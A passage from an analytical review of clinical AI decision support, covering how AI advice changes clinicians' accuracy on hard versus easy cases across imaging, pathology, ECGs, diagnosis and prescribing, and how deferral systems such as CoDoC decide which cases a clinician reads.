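With AI, the readers' sensitivity rose only on the challenging strokes, by 20.9 percentage points from 66.8%. The other 40 strokes were more visible, and all five readers found every one of them with and without AI. Challenging strokes made up 76% of the strokes in the test set but 26% of those in the hospital's records. If the readers would have found all the more visible strokes without AI, the gain with the hospital's mix of strokes would be about 5 points, compared with 16 in the test set.

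The researchers also chose the cases so that the AI's accuracy in the test set would be close to its accuracy on all 3,986 patients. Its sensitivity was 94.1% in the test set and 96.0% overall, and its specificity was 50.0% in the test set and 51.8% overall. This prevents an unusually good or bad AI result from distorting the comparison. However, if the AI has any trouble with challenging strokes, its sensitivity should be lower in a set with so many of them. Matching its overall sensitivity may therefore have favoured challenging strokes that it could detect.

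Bias in the test set could make the AI look better at finding challenging strokes than it was across all patients. The AI missed 10 of the 170 strokes in the test set, so it found at least 92% of the challenging ones there. Across all patients at the hospital, it missed about 145 strokes. If all of those were challenging, it found only 84% of the hospital's challenging strokes.

The test set was also unusually hard for people. The original radiology reports had missed about a fifth of its strokes, compared with 38 of the 932 challenging strokes in the hospital's records, or 4%. A random draw of 130 challenging strokes would have contained about five that the reports had missed, but the test set contained more than 30. The paper describes the selection as random, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Whatever the reason, the gain of 20.9 points probably applies to strokes that are especially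 hard to spot, read by inexperienced people without clinical information.

The AI made some readings worse in patients without a stroke. It marked something on about half of their scans, and 19 of its false marks led at least one reader to call a scan positive that they had correctly judged negative without AI. Eleven of these marks were in the internal capsule or the pons, two deep parts of the brain where small strokes are common. Image distortions where brain meets bone accounted for 40% of all the AI's false marks but rarely misled anyone. Readers could evidently dismiss implausible marks, so the harm occurred mainly on the stroke-free scans that looked most like strokes.

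### Tissue samples sorted by unaided errors

A lung pathology trial comes closest to testing case difficulty as measured by unaided readers' errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases from tissue images, with and without AI. The tasks included telling cancer from harmless tissue during surgery and working out where a tumour had started. The researchers ranked the cases by how many pathologists were wrong without AI, then divided them into thirds.

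| Correct diagnoses | Hardest third | Middle third | Easiest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 94.1% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Pathologists without AI | 60.4% | 90.0% | 99.2% |
| Pathologists with AI | 80.1% | 95.8% | 99.1% |

The gain was largest, at 19.6 points, on the hardest cases, where the AI was still right 94% of the time. But Guo and colleagues used the same unaided diagnoses, from only eight pathologists, to rank the cases and to measure the gain, so regression to the mean probably inflated it.

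Luck of this kind cannot explain the overall rise from 83.2% to 91.7%, because that figure includes every case. Guo and colleagues also divided the cases into thirds by the AI's confidence, which does not depend on the pathologists' luck. Accuracy rose by 10.1 points in the third where the AI was least confident and by 7.5 points in each of the other two. This suggests that gains were larger on harder cases, though the difference is much smaller than in the table.

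These pathologists gained most when the AI was least confident, whereas the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did worse with unsure predictions. The results may differ because the pathologists' AI still gave an average probability of 89% in its least confident cases and was right in about 94% of them. The pathologists also saw only its diagnosis, not its probability, so they had no middling number to misinterpret.

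Wrong AI output did some harm. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of them. The 93 matches overstate automation bias, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only 12 readings changed from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The AI's errors put few correct diagnoses at risk because the AI and the pathologists tended to be wrong about the same cases.

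Harm was more common among the 34 readings in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it. The pathologist followed the AI in 12 of these (35%), so a hospital where the AI makes more errors could see more harm. At two other hospitals, the AI was worse at distinguishing tumours that began in the lung from those that had spread there, with an AUC 0.09 to 0.12 lower than in the original test on surgical specimens.

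### Dense breasts and subtle cancers

Recent mammography studies more often split their results by breast density than by readers' errors. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), Goh, Du and colleagues had 17 Singaporean radiologists and trainees read mammograms of 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Without AI, the readers' AUC was 0.82 for dense breasts and 0.93 for non-dense breasts, so density made cancers harder to distinguish.

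With AI, the readers' AUC rose by 0.02 in both dense breasts (to 0.84) and non-dense breasts (to 0.95), and neither rise was statistically significant. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the gains were greatest in dense breasts. In dense breasts, the senior trainees improved from 0.81 to 0.85, while the consultants stayed at 0.88. All the readers saw the mammograms without AI first, so practice may account for some of the gains.

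*Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* reports that AI improved performance in dense breasts for both trainees and general radiologists. The study had only four readers, and when they called a mammogram cancerous, they were more likely to be right without AI.

Results for breast ultrasound are similar. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI raised radiologists' average AUC by 0.044 for tumours of up to 2 cm, 0.042 in dense breasts and 0.060 for tumours of 2 to 5 cm, though the last estimate was too imprecise to rule out no gain. The gain was much the same in nearly every subgroup, although the paper describes the improvement in "challenging" subgroups as marked.

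These results don't show that AI helps equally on easy and hard cancers, because density and size are only rough substitutes for difficulty.

*Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System* examined subtlety more directly, in Japanese women. Lesions with subtle signs remained difficult to detect even with AI. When the researchers excluded cases that radiologists had judged hard to see, the AI's sensitivity was 84% and its specificity was 89%, comparable to the radiologists'. Excluding those cases makes it easier to compare AI with people on ordinary cancers, but it removes the cases where readers most need help.

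### Do the gains on hard cases contradict the CAD result?

Whether an aid helps or harms on hard cases may depend on how often it is right about them. This could explain why readers gained so much on strokes and lung tissue, while skilled readers in the British trial did worse on hard mammograms. CAD correctly prompted only 4 of the 15 harder cancers (27%). The pathology AI was right about 94% of the hardest third of its cases, and the stroke AI found at least 92% of the challenging strokes in its test set.

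A simple formula shows how much this matters. For a group of equally hard cases, let

- a be the share on which the aid is right
- r be the share on which the reader is right without it
- u be the chance that a reader who would be wrong accepts right advice
- w be the chance that a reader who would be right follows wrong advice

If the errors of reader and aid are independent within the group, and nothing else changes, then

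change in accuracy = a × (1 − r) × u − (1 − a) × r × w

The pathology trial gives rough values for all four. In 797 readings, the AI was right and the pathologist had been wrong without it. The pathologist ended up right in 473 of these, so u is about 0.59. The 12 wrong changes out of 34 make w about 0.35, but this is uncertain because there were so few readings. On the hardest third, r was 0.60 and a was 0.94, so the formula predicts a gain of about 21 percentage points, close to the 19.6 that Guo and colleagues observed.

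If the same pathologists had an aid that was right on only 27% of these cases, as CAD was for the harder cancers, and trusted it just as much, their accuracy would fall by about 9 points. The aid would have to be right on 48% of the hard cases to leave their accuracy unchanged. But people would probably learn to distrust such a poor aid, and they respond differently to a prompt than to a diagnosis. Still, the same behaviour can produce a large gain with one aid and a loss with another.

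The break-even point is also higher for better readers. A pathologist who gets 80% of the hard cases right alone would need an aid that is right on about 70% of them. This is consistent with the British trial, where the readers who appeared to do worse with the aid were the most discriminating ones, and it doesn't require them to have been more gullible than their colleagues.

The aids have improved in some tasks, but the gains therefore do not show that modern clinicians handle wrong advice better than the CAD readers did. The chest X-ray experiment suggests that they do not, since the radiologists' average loss grew with the size of the AI's error, although predictions that were moderately too low tended to help.

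AI for mammography may not have improved as much on difficult cancers. In the Swiss study of interval cancers, AI gave a high score to only about half of the cancers that radiologists could see in retrospect. A low score on one of the others could still reassure a skilled reader who would otherwise have recalled the patient. None of these recent mammography studies sorted cancers by how many unaided readers missed them, so a loss like the one in the British trial could have gone unnoticed in any of them.

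## Does difficulty matter in the same way for diagnosis, heart tracings and prescribing?

Wrong advice misleads clinicians who read heart tracings, make diagnoses or prescribe drugs, much as it misleads readers of medical images. It is less clear whether wrong advice misleads them more on hard cases, because few experiments varied difficulty, and the most detailed one on prescribing made its tasks longer without making the mistakes in them harder to find.

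### Hard, complex, or laborious to check

A diagnosis is hard if clinicians working alone tend to get it wrong. This can happen even when there is very little to read, such as one photograph of a rare rash that resembles a common one. A task is complex if it has many parts to keep track of, even if each part is simple, like admitting a patient who takes eight drugs. Advice is laborious to check if it takes a lot of work to find out whether it is right. A doctor can look up a warning about two drugs in a minute, but confirming a suggested rare disease may take weeks of tests.

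Studies often treat uncertainty, complexity and the difficulty of checking advice as one thing, although each could affect reliance differently. A clinician with no firm opinion about a hard diagnosis has good reason to rely on the aid, but may also fail to recognise a correct suggestion and so keep a wrong first guess. Complexity takes up attention, so some people will leave the checking to the software, and others will click past its alerts to get through the list. If advice is hard to check, people may accept it unchecked or ignore it. A review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, concludes that they tend to accept it, and that they defer more as the output becomes harder to verify.

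### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and most ECG machines also print a suggested diagnosis. Checking the suggestion against the tracing takes skill but little effort, since both are on the same page.

In *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (2003), Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti had hospital residents read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. When the interpretation was right, seeing it raised the share of findings they read correctly from 53% to 68%. When it was wrong, seeing it lowered the share from 57% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance. The residents agreed with the wrong interpretation 68% of the time when they could see it and 35% of the time when they couldn't, so they would have made about half of these mistakes without it.

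*The role of computerized diagnostic proposals* reports a larger test with 30 junior doctors, half of them training in cardiology. They read 100 ECGs three times, first with no suggestion, then with one that was deliberately wrong for half the ECGs, and then with four, one of which was right. A single wrong suggestion reduced accuracy substantially. Four suggestions improved accuracy, but this is weak evidence for showing several, because the right answer was always among the four and the doctors were reading each ECG for the third time.

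Wrong advice can also change treatment without changing the diagnosis. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave residents the same ECG with or without a wrong computer interpretation. Both groups read the ECG much the same way, but 30% of those who saw the wrong interpretation recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Measuring only how residents read the ECG would have missed this harm. Because the experiment used a single ECG, it can't show whether difficulty matters.

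These errors can affect patients' treatment. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* followed 988 Swedish primary care patients whose ECG software had reported one of these two rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors did not correct 36 of those errors, and 12 patients received blood thinners they did not need. Some of the doctors might have made the same mistake without the software.

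### Software that suggests diagnoses

Long before language models, clinicians could type a patient's findings into a program and get a ranked list of possible diseases. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested two such programs at three American medical centres with 216 participants, split equally among faculty physicians, residents and final-year students. The researchers chose 36 hard cases and gave each participant nine. Participants listed possible diagnoses for each case, used a program, and then listed them again.

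The right diagnosis appeared on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% after it. Participants added it to 232 lists and removed it from 117. According to *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, they could list at most six diagnoses, so a new suggestion may sometimes have displaced the right one. No group simply thought about the cases again, and second thoughts probably account for some of the changes in both directions.

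*Early diagnostic suggestions* also reports that accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.8% when the students are excluded. This implies that the students' accuracy rose from about 26% to 35%, twice the physicians' gain. But the physicians also improved on average, on cases that more than half of them got wrong. In the British mammography trial, by contrast, the most skilled readers appeared to do worse with support on hard cancers.

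Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, gave 108 physicians cases grouped by difficulty and by how good the decision support program's information was likely to be. The physicians did better on easier cases and on cases where the program had better information. Because every physician used the program, we can't tell from this study whether it helped more on easy cases or hard ones. The physicians could use a helpful suggestion even when it came with irrelevant ones, whereas many mammogram readers failed to use correct prompts.

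Another program, Isabel, reminds clinicians of diagnoses they may have overlooked. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* had 76 participants work through easy and difficult simulated cases, 751 attempts in all. After using Isabel, they added at least one important diagnosis in 94 attempts, and the program seemed helpful even on easy cases. They never deleted an important diagnosis, but they deleted important tests from their plans in 44 attempts and important treatment steps in 24. As with the single ECG, a study that measured only diagnoses would have missed this harm.

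### Prescribing with more drugs to check

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports the most detailed test of complexity. In it, 120 Australian medical students prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one order that was unsafe for them. The software flagged the unsafe order for three patients and was switched off for another three. For the remaining three, it missed the unsafe order and warned against a safe one.

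A simple task had three drugs and three other facts about the patient, while a complex one had eight drugs and nine other facts. Interrupting the students during a further set of simple tasks made no significant difference. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time and were told to trust it over the alerts.

| Students who | Simple task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe order, software off | 46% | 48% |
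| Missed the unsafe order, correct alert | 8% | 9% |
| Missed the unsafe order, wrong software | 79% | 75% |
| Left out a safe drug, software off | 3% | 13% |
| Left out a safe drug, wrong software | 69% | 64% |

When the software was wrong, the share of unsafe orders missed rose by 33 percentage points in simple tasks and 27 in complex ones, so complexity did not increase the harm.

We can learn little about difficulty from this result, because the longer lists had not made the unsafe order harder to find. With the software off, students missed it almost equally often in both kinds of task. Lyell and colleagues make the same point, and suggest that the two levels of complexity may have been too similar.

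The effort of checking may also explain why complexity made so little difference to the effect of false alerts. To check an alert about one drug, a student had to open only one reference page, however many other drugs were on the list. When an alert was missing, the student had to check every drug to find the unsafe one.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) used the computer logs from the same experiment to measure how much students checked. When students opened the references, they spent 34% of their time on them in simple tasks and 20% in complex ones. Complex tasks took about twice as long, so students spent roughly a minute on the references in either case, even though complex tasks involved eight drugs instead of three. Students also spent a smaller share of their time checking when the software was on, whether it was right or wrong.

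About 46% of the students who opened the reference page that contradicted a false alert obeyed the alert anyway. The 2019 paper also cites a 2018 analysis of how mentally demanding the students found the tasks. Complex tasks were more demanding, but the students who missed unsafe orders were under less mental load than those who caught them. The students who missed the orders seem to have put in too little effort rather than been overwhelmed.

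The design probably exaggerates the harm from missing alerts because each patient had exactly one unsafe order. A student who noticed this could have stopped looking after a false alert, believing they had found the unsafe order. The wrong software always combined a false alert with a missing one, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, came closer to testing difficulty itself. Twenty-six British GPs each prescribed for 20 written cases, half coded as medium and half as hard. They then saw advice that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. After seeing the advice, the GPs changed a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of decisions and a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%.

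Lyell and colleagues report that in the published version of this study the GPs were less accurate on the hard cases before they saw advice, but that difficulty did not affect how often wrong advice misled them. The test was weak because there were only about 27 harmful changes in total. If medium and hard cases gave equal opportunity for these changes, the split would have had to be about 20 to 7 to rule out chance. By contrast, in another experiment with written cases, users made more mistakes after wrong advice when the case was difficult, but difficulty did not affect whether they accepted right advice.

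### Advice from language models

The best-known early trial found little benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through written cases and randomly chose some of them to have access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

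Later trials are more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But physicians with AI did not reliably beat AI alone. One reason may be that people stick to their first ideas. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians tended to keep the list of diagnoses they had made before consulting the model.

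*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for comparison with imaging. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

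The published counts show that the model and the physicians shared some errors. The model was wrong in 9% of the decisions that physicians had got right alone and 20% of those they had got wrong. Mammography software showed a similar pattern. But the model was still right four times out of five when physicians had been wrong, which explains why the gains were so much larger than the losses.

Citations strongly affected how physicians responded to the model. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians accepted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 decisions if they thought a source supported the model's answer, and in 2 of 25 if they didn't.

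Chanda and colleagues treat this as a safety risk, and it probably is one, since citations are meant to make advice easier to check. But the same physicians rated the sources and chose the final answer, so those already persuaded by the model may have judged the sources more generously. Sources that seem to support a wrong answer may also be more common for ambiguous questions. In that case, part of the apparent effect of citations would be due to difficulty. Randomly attaching convincing or unconvincing sources to the same wrong answers would separate the effect of citations from that of difficulty.

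In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians were given six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For one group the suggestions were free of errors, and for the other the researchers had inserted serious ones. The second group scored significantly lower, although all the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Like the mammography experiment with false BI-RADS suggestions, this trial compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. A model's fluent prose might make its errors more persuasive than an alert or a mark on an image, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

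Inexperienced physicians gain most from language models too. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) reports that non-specialists' stroke treatment decisions improved from 60% correct to 85%. Expert specialists, who started higher, did not improve significantly.

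The models in these experiments are old by late 2026 standards. GPT-4 dates from 2023, GPT-4o from 2024, and Llama 4 Scout, which Chanda and colleagues used with their physicians, from April 2025. On separate questions they wrote from recent case reports, Llama 4 with access to sources got 62% right and GPT-5 got 81%, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5. A current model would presumably give wrong advice less often. But physicians wouldn't necessarily be better at spotting the remaining errors. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on automation when it was highly accurate.

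### How much of the imaging pattern recurs?

Three of the studies recorded answers before and after advice, so their gains and losses can be set side by side.

| Study | Right before advice | Wrong answers put right | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues, suggestion programs | 39.5% | 20% | 15% |
| Goddard, prescribing advice | 50.4% | 26% | 10% |
| Chanda and colleagues, language model | 70.8% | 51% | 4% |

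Advice improved some decisions and worsened others in all three tasks, with a net gain in each. The balance of benefit to harm improves down the table, but the tasks also get easier, and the aids get more accurate at least between the last two rows (70% and about 88% correct).

Clinicians' willingness to give up a right answer seems to vary less. When the dermatology physicians had the right answer and the model was wrong, they gave up their answer in 17 of 48 decisions, or 35%. The pathologists in the lung tissue trial did so at the same rate. Goddard's GPs received wrong advice on about 156 decisions, and roughly 79 of their initial answers would have been right. If wrong advice caused all 27 harmful changes, the rate was about 34%. The rates are this close partly by luck, because each is based on a few dozen decisions. But their similarity fits the earlier explanation that an aid's effect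 on hard cases depends mainly on how often it is right about them.

The loss among the most skilled readers on hard cancers has no clear counterpart outside imaging. The specialists in the blood disease and stroke studies did not gain significantly on average, but they could still have done worse on hard cases. None of the experiments described here compared experts with and without advice on cases that a separate group of unaided clinicians had ranked by difficulty.

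## Can software decide which cases a clinician should read?

An aid tends to help on cases it gets right and harm on cases it gets wrong. One way to limit the harm is to let software decide the cases it handles well and leave the rest to a clinician, who reads them without seeing its output. Researchers call this deferral. They usually test it by taking old cases with recorded clinician decisions and calculating what would have happened if software had decided some of them instead. Unless stated otherwise, the clinical results below come from such simulations, which assume that clinicians would decide the deferred cases exactly as they did before.

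### Abstaining when unsure

In the simplest version, the model abstains when its confidence is low. C. K. Chow worked out the theory of this "reject option" in 1970, and it now usually goes by the name of selective prediction. The model gives each case a confidence c between 0 and 1, and decides the case only if c reaches a chosen threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = cases the model decides ÷ all cases

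selective risk = errors among the cases it decides ÷ cases it decides

A higher confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the model is right more often when it is more confident, lowers the risk too. Suppose a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1 and handing over a case carries a fixed penalty k. If c is the true chance that the model is right, deciding has an expected penalty of 1 − c, so the model should abstain whenever c is below 1 − k. With k at 0.05, it decides only when its chance of being right is at least 95%.

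In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested software on past mammograms. The software classified the examinations it was most certain about and referred the rest to a radiologist. According to Hospital Healthcare, the combination had a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 93.8%, both higher than the radiologist's alone, and the software could have handled 60.7% of the examinations.

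Medical Xpress' *AI assistance may improve accuracy of breast cancer screening* (2022) also reports that the software's AUC was 0.982 on the examinations it decided itself. This very high figure can't be compared with a radiologist's accuracy on all examinations, because the software decided only those for which its confidence was high.

Abstention is limited because the model hands over a case when its confidence is low, without estimating whether the clinician will do better.

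### Comparing the model with the clinician

Learning to defer fills that gap. Madras and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed the theory in 2020. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the standard loss, which in plain notation is

loss = average over cases of g(x) × [model wrong on x] + (1 − g(x)) × [clinician wrong on x]

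Here g(x) is the probability that the model decides case x, and each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For any one case, the expected loss is a weighted average of two error probabilities. It is lowest when all the weight goes to the smaller one, so the best rule is

defer x if P(clinician wrong on x) < P(model wrong on x)

The model's confidence estimates only its own accuracy, but whether it should hand a case to a clinician also depends on how often clinicians get such cases right. If the model is 70% confident and clinicians are right 60% of the time, the model should keep the case. If it is 95% confident and clinicians are right 99% of the time, it should hand the case over.

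Missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm, and reading a case takes a clinician's time. *MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026), a study of glaucoma screening, accounts for both by assigning penalties to errors and to the use of a clinician's time. A case goes to a clinician if the expected penalty for the clinician's errors, plus the penalty for their time, is less than the expected penalty for the model's errors.

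Giving some errors more weight than others can change who should read a case. Suppose a model classifies a patient as healthy, with a 4% chance of disease. A clinician would detect the disease in half of the patients who have it and raise a false alarm for 10% of those who don't. The model is wrong 4% of the time and the clinician 11.6%, so if all errors count equally, the model's answer should stand. If a missed disease counts as much as 20 false alarms, the expected harm per patient, measured in false alarms, is 0.80 for the model and about 0.50 for the clinician. The case should then go to the clinician, provided the reduction in harm is worth the clinician's time.

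### Four kinds of case

An invented example with 1,000 cases shows what deferral can and cannot do.

| Type of case | Number | Model wrong | Clinician wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 700 | 3% | 5% | Model |
| Hard for the clinician only | 100 | 3% | 50% | Model |
| Hard for the model only | 100 | 40% | 5% | Clinician |
| Hard for both | 100 | 40% | 50% | Model |

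The clinician alone would make 140 errors and the model alone would make 104. If each case goes to whichever does better on it, the total falls to 69, and the clinician reads only 100 cases.

Other rules that sound sensible do worse. If the clinician reads the 200 cases that are hard for the model, the total is 79. If the clinician instead reads the 200 cases that clinicians find hard, on the grounds that difficult cases need a human, the total is 161, which is worse than leaving every case to the model or every case to the clinician.

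Of the 69 errors under the best rule, 40 are in the group of 100 cases that are hard for both model and clinician. If their errors are independent within that group, both are wrong on 20 cases, and choosing between them cannot prevent those errors. The clinician would have been right on the other 20 cases that the model gets wrong, but the rule would need more information to identify them.

The benefit also depends on how much the model's hard cases overlap with the clinician's, as in the covariance model for CAD. If the same 200 cases were hard for both, deferral could not improve on the model's 104 errors. If the two sets of 200 did not overlap, the total would fall to 34.

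In some real tasks, clinicians and models seem to have strengths that overlap little. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring of the liver. A system that chose between them reduced the number of scans needing a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

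### How CoDoC works

The best-known clinical system is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022). It was designed to work with any existing diagnostic AI, because hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial product. For each past case, it needs only the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis.

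From these it estimates whether deferring would help at each score. Suppose the AI recalls every woman who scores above some threshold. For a woman below it, deferring changes the outcome only if the clinician recalls her. If sensitivity has a weight of λ and specificity a weight of 1 − λ, the gain from deferring at score z is

gain(z) = λ × P(score z and clinician recalls, given cancer) − (1 − λ) × P(score z and clinician recalls, given no cancer)

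Above the threshold, deferring changes the outcome only if the clinician does not recall the woman. The gain from deferring is the number of healthy women spared a recall minus the number of cancers missed, with the same weights. CoDoC defers wherever this gain is positive.

Only a few cancers receive any given score, so the raw estimates are noisy, and many different cut-offs fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimates before choosing cut-offs. With a large set of past cases, this gave nearly the same results as Leibig and colleagues' direct search for cut-offs, but it did better when data were scarce.

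The main test used mammograms of 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. That long follow-up includes many cancers that nobody could have seen on the images, which helps explain the low sensitivities.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
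| CoDoC with first reader, set for fewer recalls | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for more cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for fewer recalls | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The most convincing result comes from CoDoC with two readers, set to reduce recalls. It was at least as good as ordinary double reading on both measures, while human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman and recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000. According to the abstract, false positives fell by 25%, but the specificities in the table imply a fall of about 20%.

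Dvijotham and colleagues also describe CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload, but this claim is weaker. That version had a sensitivity of 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for double reading, so it would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. By the study's criterion, a measure is no worse if the data rule out a fall of more than five percentage points. That is generous for screening, where a five-point fall in specificity means about 50 more false recalls per 1,000 women.

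The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial products that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. With three of them, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone. It did not improve on the other two, which were the strongest of the five and clearly better than the radiologists.

To see whether a better rule could have helped those two products, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate bands of scores and fitted the bands to the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even then, CoDoC did hardly better than the AI alone. So as an AI improves, there may be fewer cases worth handing to a clinician, at least for a rule that uses only the AI's score. A rule that also used the X-ray might still find some.

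Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting of this research hypothetical. The clinicians had made all their decisions years earlier, without knowing that software might choose their cases.

### Errors the model is sure about

Deferral works only if the score separates cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong. If the model detects no sign of a tumour that is present, it will score the case as very likely normal and no clinician will read it. CoDoC can learn that clinicians are often more accurate than the AI on cases with a certain score, but it treats all those cases alike.

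Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the model's uncertainty to the rule for deferring cases to a clinician. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs, their system deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for an ordinary learning-to-defer system with the same overall accuracy score. They also report that in some tests the model gave many patients a wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

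For a chatbot that reads images, the most convenient measure is the confidence it states with its answer. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight models whether brain MRI slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. They then tried every possible confidence threshold on 1,206 slices from patients treated for brain tumours. No threshold for any model picked out a set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less, even though the researchers could choose the threshold after seeing the results. With an error rate of up to 10% allowed, one model could have kept its answers on 24.4% of the slices, and the others on at most 2.5%.

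The models' stated confidence depended more on which answer they gave than on whether it was right. Gemma-4-12B, which did best at the 10% level, averaged 0.969 confidence when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. Its "no" answers averaged 0.905 whether they were right or wrong. Confidence also hardly changed with the size of the abnormality, although the models missed more than half of the smallest ones. A clinic that used stated confidence to decide which slices a clinician should read would get little warning about the slices the models were most likely to miss.

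These models also performed poorly, with none reaching an average of sensitivity and specificity of 70% on these patients, and stronger models might do better. The reference labels came from outlines of the abnormality drawn using several types of scan, so some abnormalities may have been invisible on the single slice each model was given. When the analysis was restricted to large abnormalities and clearly separate normal slices, all four models tested that way still missed the 5% target.

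Using past cases to recalibrate a model's confidence can turn it into a more realistic probability. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models that judged whether lung nodules were malignant. The language model settled 76.5% of cases, the uncertain ones went to another AI, and the combined system had an AUC of 0.92. The study did not test whether the system could spare clinicians work, since the uncertain cases went to an AI instead of a clinician, and somebody had to assess each scan before the model could be used. The model read a text description built from standard ratings of each nodule's margins, shape and texture.

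This kind of recalibration also cannot help if the confidence scores rank the cases in the wrong order. Raising or lowering all the scores together leaves the same answers at the top, which is why Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found that recalibration would not change their result.

### Thresholds at a new site

Even a sound threshold can fail for a different group of patients. In the brain MRI study, 70% of the tumour patients' slices were abnormal, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% of slices were abnormal and the model misread normal and abnormal slices at the same rates, 81% of its "yes" answers would be wrong, because there would be far more normal slices for it to misread. A hospital that accepted "yes" answers automatically would need to check how often they were wrong for its own patients.

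CoDoC worked fairly well at one new site. The researchers tested an AI at an American screening centre whose images were new to it, and its accuracy dropped. They then fitted the deferral rule to 8,783 local examinations, including 139 cancers. In a separate local test, CoDoC had a sensitivity of 56.9%, compared with 50.0% for the centre's radiologists and 48.3% for the AI alone, with similar specificity. The interval for the gain over the radiologists was 0.4 to 13.2 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The researchers also report that 40 local cases were enough to improve on both the radiologists and the AI alone, which is surprising because 40 ordinary cases from this centre would usually include one cancer or none.

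Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, studied a narrower kind of deferral, in which software may only dismiss mammograms as normal and radiologists read the rest. The training procedure repeatedly recalculates the dismissal threshold and penalises the model when a cancer scores close to it. With a target of sending at least 98% of cancers to radiologists, the model dismissed 19.7% of examinations in a Canadian dataset and 14.3% in an American and Australian one. The researchers also trained the model on the American and Australian dataset, reset the threshold using some of the Canadian cases, and tested it on the Canadian dataset, where it dismissed 13.0% of examinations.

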